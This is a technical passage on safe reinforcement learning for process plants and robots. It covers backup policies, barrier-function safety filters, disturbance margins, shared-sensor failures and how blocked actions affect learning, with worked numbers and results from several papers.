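Stopping an exothermic reactor is harder because the reactants already inside continue to produce heat after the feed closes. Cutting the power could make matters worse by stopping the coolant pump.

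In the simple reactor model used earlier, $\psi$ measures heat production relative to cooling, and the reactor can settle at a steady temperature only if $\psi$ is at most 0.368. Suppose deposits have raised $\psi$ to 0.4. A backup that increases the cooling by 5% lowers $\psi$ to 0.381, which is still too high, so the reactor runs away whatever its temperature when the backup starts. An increase of 25% lowers $\psi$ to 0.32. The reactor can then settle at 5.4 °C above the coolant temperature, provided that the extra cooling starts before the reactor is 15.6 °C above it.

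A backup policy that returned the valves to their usual settings would fail here, because those settings no longer have a safe resting state. Engineers would have to hold back some cooling capacity from the task policy, or provide a more drastic measure such as dumping the contents into cold liquid. Dumping ruins the batch, so a learner couldn't rely on it as the everyday backup while exploring.

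A backup policy can also become unsuitable when conditions change. *Policy Library CBF* therefore simulates several candidate policies in parallel, since one may keep the system within its limits where another would not. For a reactor, these might be stronger cooling, a reduced feed and dumping the contents.

### Testing the backup where the learner goes

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) measured how well backup policies worked on three simulated walking robots. For each robot, they first trained a backup policy to stand the robot up and stabilise it from widely varied starting positions. The backup took over whenever the learner left a region around the upright position. After training, they replayed the backup from the states the learner had actually brought the robot into.

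On two robots, the backup succeeded in 97% to 100% of these replays. On the third, a four-legged robot called Ant, it succeeded in only 70% to 91%. Ant must balance in three dimensions, and its backup had learned under a strong penalty for large control signals, which limited how firmly it could correct. The figures come from one representative run per robot.

Ant's weak backup had a large effect on training:

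| Method on Ant | Average falls during training |
|---|---|
| No backup | 37,600 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 51,987 |
| Another published recovery method, adapted | 55,202 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 |

The two adapted methods fell more often than the learner without a backup. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the learner keeps returning to unsafe states, the backup keeps failing, and the learner never learns to avoid those states by itself. SafeExplorer's learner also imitates the backup's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. When the researchers switched the backup off after training, this learner fell 90 times, compared with 939 for one trained without a backup.

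Another simulated robot fell about three times as often with poor backups as with none. The group therefore recommends measuring a backup's success rate before training and rejecting the backup if the rate is too low. This is sensible for plants too, but the test states have to resemble those the learner will reach, which engineers don't fully know in advance.

A plant would also need a much higher rate. A backup that succeeds 97% of the time and has to act once a day fails about 11 times a year.

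### When control goes back and forth

A learner can also undermine a good backup by steering the plant straight back towards danger. Model predictive shielding returns control to the task policy as soon as it proposes an acceptable action. Suppose a poor learner in BurnSim proposes "increase" at every step, and the shield uses the fast backup. After the climb to 0.85, the backup cuts the fuel to half. The shield then allows one "increase", because the backup could still save the turbine afterwards, and rejects the next.

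From then on, the fuel moves between 0.45 and 0.55, and control switches between policies about every second step. The humming stays between about 5.9 and 7.17, which is the damaging level at half fuel. The average reward is about −0.6, compared with 1.00 for holding half fuel with minimal humming. No step is fatal, so the safety proof holds, but the turbine never recovers and even a small model error could break it.

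The 2008 method avoids this by keeping the backup policy in control until the plant returns to a known state. Reducing the humming to its minimum would take about 25 more steps. The same learner would then need the backup about once every 40 steps. On a real plant, fewer handovers would also reduce wear on valves and pumps.

### Allowing for disturbances and model error

The proof that a simulated backup run keeps the plant safe assumes that the real run will match the simulated one. Several recent versions of backup control barrier functions drop this assumption. They require the simulated run to stay clear of the limits by a margin, and reduce the margin as they learn more about the plant.

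In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2026), an observer compares the plant's measured motion with the model's prediction and treats the difference as a disturbance. The simulation then includes the estimated disturbance. The real run can differ from the simulated one after time $\tau$ by at most

$$\delta(\tau)=\left(\frac{v}{L^2}+\frac{\epsilon}{L}\right)\left(e^{L\tau}-1\right)-\frac{v}{L}\,\tau$$

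where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in the current estimate, $v$ is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change, and $L$ limits how quickly two nearby runs can separate under the backup controller. The filter converts $\delta$ into a safety margin.

One of the paper's tests uses the cart that accelerates towards a wall, with a disturbance of up to 0.08 m/s² that changes by at most 0.016 m/s² per second. If the observer has a time constant of one second, the formula gives these margins:

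| Look-ahead | Margin at the start | Margin once the estimate has settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.58 m | 0.17 m |
| 4 seconds | 5.08 m | 1.65 m |

The margin grows steeply with the look-ahead, which is a problem for plants that recover slowly. But much of the margin comes from the general formula, and engineers who know their plant well can often find a smaller bound. For example, a constant disturbance of 0.08 m/s² can move this cart by only 0.16 m in two seconds.

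The margin also depends on the backup controller. If the controller brings nearby runs closer together, errors can't build up in this way. In the reactor model, nearby runs converge at low temperatures but separate above the point where the divergence criterion triggers a warning, so predictions become less reliable just as the backup becomes urgent.

In simulation, the ordinary filter let the cart cross the limit. The new filter kept the cart safe and allowed higher speeds than an earlier method that always assumes the worst disturbance. In a second simulation, it prevented a quadrotor from crashing after the operator lost contact. The method assumes known bounds on the disturbance and its rate of change, a backup controller that can keep the plant in the final region under any such disturbance, and perfect knowledge of the plant's state.

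*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) deals with unknown constants in the model, such as mass or friction. Engineers provide a lower and an upper bound for each constant, and the backup has to work for every combination of values within those bounds. The program then estimates the constants during operation, with a guaranteed bound on each estimate's error.

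In one simulated test, a quadrotor was about 59% heavier than its model assumed. The ordinary filter intervened too late, and the quadrotor dropped below its minimum altitude. The adaptive filter kept it within the limits. This is a single example, but it shows how a backup that is safe according to the model can fail because the real machine is harder to move.

The margins can leave the adaptive filter with no acceptable action. It can then hand over to the backup controller, which remains safe if the assumptions hold. The method treats the unknown constants as fixed, but deposits and wear change a plant over time. Its guarantee doesn't depend on varied data, but the estimates in the paper's example improve only when the data contain enough information. The margins might therefore stay large for a long time in a plant that runs steadily.

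Sensors add another source of error, because a backup controller acts on an estimate of the plant's state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the simulated run with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one. The method requires known bounds on the measurement noise and the estimation error, and the paper leaves out disturbances. A real plant can have noisy sensors, disturbances and a poor model all at once, so engineers can't rely on a method that handles only one of these problems.

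### Equipment that breaks while it waits

A spare pump or an emergency valve may stand idle for months. If it breaks during that time, nobody notices until a test or an emergency.

The average probability that such equipment is broken when the plant needs it is about $\lambda T/2$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $T$ is the time between tests, as in the calculation for integrity levels. The rate is multiplied by half the interval because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. At 0.1 failures a year, the probability is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests.

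The test has to cover the part that fails. If half the failures occur in the valve, and staff test the valve yearly but everything else monthly, the figure is about 2.7%. Regular use also reveals faults. The chiller trials switched between the learned and the basic controller every day, so a broken basic controller would have shown up quickly. Operators expected to take over by hand may need regular practice for a similar reason.

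The formula doesn't fit a learned policy because the policy's errors are there from the first day. If the policy chooses the wrong action in 5% of emergencies, testing it every month instead of every year won't reduce that figure. Repeating the test from the same state will usually produce the same result.

Engineers need to test a learned backup from many different states. If it succeeds in all of 300 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for states drawn the same way as those in the trials.

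### A shared sensor and the combined risk

A dangerous event causes damage if the safety function misses it or if the backup fails. Take 2% for the missed warnings and 5% for the backup failures. These figures, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative and don't come from a real plant. If the two are independent, the combined risk per dangerous event is

$$0.02+0.98\times0.05=0.069$$

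or 6.9%. Independence hardly matters at this stage, because either failure is enough to cause damage. Whatever the overlap between them, the total lies between 5% and 7%.

Adding an interlock that fails 1% of the time cuts the risk to 1% of 6.9%, or about 0.07%, but only if the interlock is independent of the other two layers and acts early enough to save the plant.

Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor sticks at a normal reading of 4.7 °C above the coolant while the real temperature rises. The safety function keeps approving actions, so the backup is never called. An interlock connected to the same sensor won't trip either. Methods that assume a bounded measurement error don't help, because the error grows with the temperature.

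If one in ten of the failures in the first two layers comes from a sensor shared with the interlock, the interlock fails in all of those cases and in 1% of the rest:

$$0.069\times(0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01)\approx0.0075$$

The table compares the arrangements for a plant with ten dangerous events a year:

| Protection | Risk per event | Damage about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function and backup only | 6.9% | 17 months |
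| With an independent interlock | 0.07% | 145 years |
| With an interlock that shares a sensor | 0.75% | 13 years |
| The same, with an interlock ten times as reliable | 0.70% | 14 years |

Making the interlock ten times as reliable hardly helps, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor. A separate sensor reduces the risk to about a tenth.

Similarly, one version of the taxiing aircraft's fallback uses additional sensors when the camera-based controller fails. In simulation, this considerably reduced the set of states that lead to failure. But the simulated sensors returned the true values plus some noise, so the simulation didn't test what happens if they fail too. In a plant, two separate temperature sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or a connection to the vessel that clogs, or if the same technician calibrates both incorrectly. Engineers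 have to look for such links one by one, because they can't be found from the reliability of each part alone.

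## What the safety layer costs in performance and learning

Even if they never fail, a safety function and a backup policy block some harmless actions, and every blocked action changes the data the task policy learns from.

### Safe plans that a filter blocks

Filters that simulate the backup policy usually check whether it could still keep the plant safe after the next action, but not whether the task policy would have stayed safe by itself. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup" and consider it a common cause of needless intervention. A filter with a weaker backup blocks more plans that would have been safe.

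BurnSim, the simplified turbine, shows how much output can be lost this way. Suppose the task policy repeatedly raises the fuel step by step from 0.25 to 0.80 and lowers it again in the same way. By BurnSim's equations, the average reward is 1.166, which matches the published optimum to three decimal places. The turbine is never in danger, and the lowest reward in the cycle is about 0.25.

Model predictive shielding allows the whole cycle with the fast backup, which cuts fuel at every step. With the slow backup, which cuts fuel only at every second step, it blocks the step to 0.80, because that backup couldn't keep the turbine safe from that point. This intervention is unnecessary, because the task policy would have cut fuel fast enough anyway.

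The learner can recover most of the loss. If it stops at 0.75, stays there for two extra steps and then comes down, the shield allows every step even with the slow backup. The average is then 1.157, less than 1% below the optimum. BurnSim's two fixed limits (a maximum fuel level of 0.80 and a forced fuel cut while the humming is above 1.2) do not reduce performance, because the optimal cycle exceeds 1.2 only while it is already cutting fuel.

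### Three filters in a corridor

Other tasks offer no such way around the filter. In one of the simulations by Kim and colleagues, a robot has to travel along a corridor at no more than 1.5 metres per second. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 metres per second. The backup policy drives the robot into a side pocket, where the obstacle can't hit it. In another simulation, a car follows a clear motorway lane, and the backup policy moves it to an empty lane further over. The table gives the share of time for which each filter left the task controller's action unchanged, averaged over five trials:

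| Filter | Corridor | Reached the end of the corridor? | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never finished the task. Gatekeeper kept the robot in the pocket for one pass, then let it leave once it could still retreat later. On the motorway, the other two filters started lane changes that the car didn't need. The barrier function's intervention percentages may make its behaviour look worse than it was, because they count a slight correction the same as a complete takeover.

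Gatekeeper accepts the task action wherever model predictive shielding does, and Kim and colleagues prove almost the same for the barrier function. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of states in which a filter leaves the task action alone, then

$$ \operatorname{int}_{\mathcal R}(\mathcal I_{\text{BCBF}})\subseteq\mathcal I_{\text{GK}}$$

Here $\operatorname{int}_{\mathcal R}$ denotes the interior relative to the recoverable set $\mathcal R$, which leaves out the states at the edge of the set. At the edge, the barrier function may accept an action now and change it an instant later, whereas Gatekeeper accepts the action only if the task policy can safely stay in control for some time, however short.

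In practice, gatekeeper can test only a limited number of switching times. If it tests too few, or doesn't look far enough ahead, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### Backups that cover more states

Engineers can instead enlarge the set of states from which a backup can recover. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) does this with RLBUS, a method that adds a learned backup policy to several hand-designed ones. Each hand-designed policy can keep the system indefinitely within a small region. The learned policy, a neural network, is trained to steer the system into one of these regions from further away, and the hand-designed policy for that region then takes over.

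The filter counts a state as recoverable if at least one of the backups succeeds in a simulated run. An untrained backup network therefore does no harm, which is also true of the learned backup of Yun and colleagues. As the network improves, the learner can explore further. Rabiee and Safari collect the training data along the paths that the task policy tries to take, so the network doesn't have to learn about the entire state space.

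Training produced no reported safety violations, but the only example is an inverted pendulum, and the method needs a known model. A plant that runs continuously would lose its protection if the program updated the network while the plant was in a state from which only the old version could recover. Engineers would have to keep the old version available until the new one could take over.

Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, combine several existing backups. If each backup can keep the plant safe in its own region, then the plant is safe anywhere in the combined region. The difficulty is to let the plant move from one region to another without abrupt switching. For regions with known margins, the filter solves one quadratic program with a condition for each backup $j$:

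$$\dot h_j\ge-\alpha(h_j)-\omega\,\rho(h_j-h)$$

Here $h_j$ is the plant's margin inside region $j$, and $h$ is the largest of these margins. The function $\rho$ is zero when $h_j=h$ and positive otherwise, and the program chooses $\omega\ge0$. For the region with the largest margin, the last term is zero, so the usual barrier condition applies. For a region that the plant has left, the program can increase $\omega$ until the condition no longer restricts the action. Where regions overlap, one action has to satisfy all their conditions, and engineers have to check that such an action exists. A similar program handles the larger regions that come from simulated backup runs.

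In one simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within 80° of a set direction. It could follow a path along the edge of the permitted range with five backups, each steering to a different orientation, but not with one. In another, a satellite with very weak thrusters followed its intended orbit around an asteroid most closely when the filter combined several backups. Ong and colleagues present these results mainly as plotted paths, so it is hard to tell how much range each extra backup adds. A process plant with several steady operating points, each with its own controller, seems well suited to this method.

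A third approach, from *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026), reuses earlier backup runs. When a simulated run returns to the final region, the program stores a chain of small regions along it. The backup leads from each of these regions to the next, and eventually to the final region. A later simulation can stop as soon as it reaches any stored region, so the filter can approve states farther from the final region without longer simulations.

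In the test, a simulated quadrotor had to descend from a height of 11 metres to 0 through a slot one metre wide. The backup policy was to climb back to a hover at 12 metres.

| Filter | Look-ahead | Where the descent ended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 s | 8.64 m |
| Standard | 7.5 s | 5.04 m |
| Standard | 10 s | at the goal |
| With memory | 5 s | at the goal |

By the end, the program had stored 6,229 regions. Searching them added at most half a millisecond to each decision, while doubling the look-ahead would have added about 1.3 milliseconds. The stored regions therefore save only a little computing time here, but they might save more in a plant that takes hours to recover. Like minimum-reward samples, they are valid only for the backup policy that produced them. A plant with many more state variables than the quadrotor's six might also need far more regions. Uzun and Daş leave the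 problem of limiting their number to future work.

### What a blocked action teaches the learner

Suppose BurnSim has reached a fuel level of 0.85, the learner proposes "increase", and the backup policy cuts the fuel instead. The reward for that step is 2.48, and the program has to credit it to either the proposed action or the one that was carried out.

If the program credits "increase", the learner learns that proposing this action at 0.85 is harmless. That is true with the filter in place, but without it the action would destroy the turbine. If the program credits "decrease", the record is correct, but the learner gets no data about "increase", so it may overrate that action indefinitely and keep proposing it. The program could also credit "increase" and subtract a penalty. This discourages the learner from relying on the filter, but it also discourages actions that the filter blocked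 needlessly, and somebody has to choose the size of the penalty.

Some learning methods can use data from any controller. Q-learning, for example, can learn the value of "decrease" no matter which policy chose it. Policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO, are more sensitive to which policy chose an action. They make actions with good results more probable, and their calculation assumes that the task policy chose those actions.

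The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each step by the probability that the task policy would have chosen the action, divided by the probability that the backup would. But many backups always choose the same action in a given state. With continuous actions, such a backup has no probability density to divide by, so the ratio is undefined.

SafeExplorer, the method that Daneshmand and colleagues tested on walking robots, corrects the gradient in another way:

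$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal M}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\right]$$

$\mathcal M$ is the set of states in which the task policy $\pi$ is in control, and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole run, including the backup's part. The sum leaves out the backup's actions because changing the task policy's parameters doesn't change what the backup does in a given state. Only the task policy's actions therefore receive credit or blame, but a failed recovery still counts against them. The proof assumes that the state alone triggers the handover, so it doesn't directly cover a filter that checks each proposed action.

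Daneshmand and colleagues compared this with two other treatments, using the same backup and the same learning algorithm for each. These are the average falls during training on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that moves in a vertical plane, and Go1, a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot:

| Treatment of interventions | HalfCheetah | Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 3,899 | 17,458 |
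| Credit the proposed action | 1,298 | 1,753 |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty | 1,135 | 5,410 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 |

The second row shows Recovery RL adapted to PPO. The original uses Q-learning, which is consistent with its treatment of blocked actions, so the table doesn't show how well the original would have done.

The corrected gradient accounts for only part of SafeExplorer's advantage. By itself, it gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. Imitating successful recoveries mattered most on the Ant robot, whose backup policy often failed. Without this imitation, at most two of ten training runs reached the target reward. A version with the uncorrected gradient earned at least as much reward as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Go1, but it fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on Go1.

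The fall counts also leave out falls that occurred while the backups were being trained. If all of those falls are counted against a single training run, SafeExplorer's reduction in falls compared with ordinary PPO shrinks from 43-fold to twofold on Ant, and from 21-fold to less than threefold on Go1. A plant that already has a sound basic controller avoids these additional falls.

### Ending the run at the first intervention

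In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) end the learner's record of a run when the backup intervenes, with a final reward of −1. The backup still brings the real system to safety. Ending the record there avoids the question of how to assign credit for the backup's actions, and any ordinary learning algorithm can use the data.

Their method, SAILR, also decides differently when to intervene. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ and then follows the backup policy $\mu$. The backup takes over if

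$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

The left-hand side is the risk that the proposed action adds compared with calling the backup immediately. Suppose the risk is already 10% whatever the controller does. A rule with a fixed limit of 5% would block every proposal, even those that add no risk, while SAILR would allow those. However, the allowance $\eta$ applies separately to each step. If it is 0.1%, a hundred accepted actions could together add as much as 10 percentage points of risk.

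The method comes with two guarantees for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ when it runs without the backup:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad \bar V^{\hat\pi}\le\bar V^{\mu}+\varepsilon$$

$V$ is the return and $\bar V$ the discounted probability of failure. $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the comparison policy, such as the best safe one, would trigger an intervention. $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the learner's return and the best possible return in its altered problem. The first guarantee limits the loss of performance, and the second keeps the trained policy almost as safe as the backup. Both hold without a model of the plant, provided the intervention rule meets certain conditions.

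Both guarantees can be weak in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a $P$ of 5% allows a loss of up to 10% of that maximum, plus $\varepsilon$. In BurnSim with the slow backup, the optimal cycle would trigger an intervention in every run, so the guarantee would not limit the loss, although the actual loss can be below 1%.

The safety guarantee depends on very accurate learning. With $\gamma=0.99$, returns can reach 100, and the learned policy's return must be within 0.01 of the optimum to keep the added risk below one percentage point. Engineers could hardly verify this for a neural network. But in simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR had far fewer unsafe runs during training than standard methods, and that its final policies could run safely without intervention.

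### Taking the safety layer away

A policy trained behind a safety layer isn't necessarily safe without it. The quadrotor policy of Yun and colleagues never flew safely without its last layer. It had learned with that layer in place, so training did little to discourage actions that the layer would correct anyway. Wagener and colleagues similarly object that the 2008 method of Hans and colleagues doesn't let the learner become safe by itself.

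SafeExplorer gives the policy more to learn from by having it imitate successful recoveries. On Ant, with its backup switched off, the policy fell 90 times and earned an average reward of 3,124. The next-best variant fell 460 times and earned 1,215, and the two adapted recovery methods earned less than 100. On Go1, however, the policy did worse without its backup than with it, and the backup was still in control about 5% of the time at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the backup as permanent.

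A plant should keep its safety layer too, since even 90 falls would be far too many. How well the task policy performs without it still matters, because a policy that relies on the filter triggers the backup more often, and the backup could fail each time.

### Building safety into the task policy

Constrained training, like the method of Geibel and Wysotzki, searches for the policy with the highest return among those that keep expected violations below a limit. It needs no switch, backup policy or plant model, and no safety function to check actions during operation. The task policy chooses every action itself, so none are blocked. If training succeeds, the policy keeps expected violations below the limit on its own.

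Daneshmand and colleagues tested two well-known methods of this kind, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode:

| Method | HalfCheetah: falls / reward | Ant: falls / reward | Go1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 17 / 2,768 | 838 / 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 / 2,743 | 3,586 / 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 / 3,855 | 866 / 2,698 | 830 |

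On HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy, both constrained methods stayed within their limit. PPO-Lagrangian reached the lowest reward target after about one fall, compared with eight for SafeExplorer. On Ant and Go1, both methods exceeded the limit. CPO ended at 0.96 falls per episode on Go1, about 19 times its limit, and fell more often during training than unconstrained PPO. Lagrangian methods don't guarantee a safe policy during training. CPO is designed to stay within the limit at every policy update, but Wagener and colleagues point out that both kinds of method can be numerically unstable.

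Even a policy that meets the limit may not be safe enough, because the limit usually applies to an average over episodes. If each episode is a one-day batch, a limit of 0.05 violations per episode allows about 18 a year. That may be acceptable for off-specification product or brief excursions above a comfort temperature, like those in the chiller trials, but it isn't for a burst vessel. A much smaller limit doesn't solve the problem, because violations would be too rare for the learner to estimate their average.

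Engineers could combine the two approaches, using constrained training for limits that a plant may occasionally exceed and a separate filter for limits it must never cross. If the training also halved how often the backup had to act, it would halve the expected number of failed recoveries, provided that the remaining emergencies were no harder to recover from.
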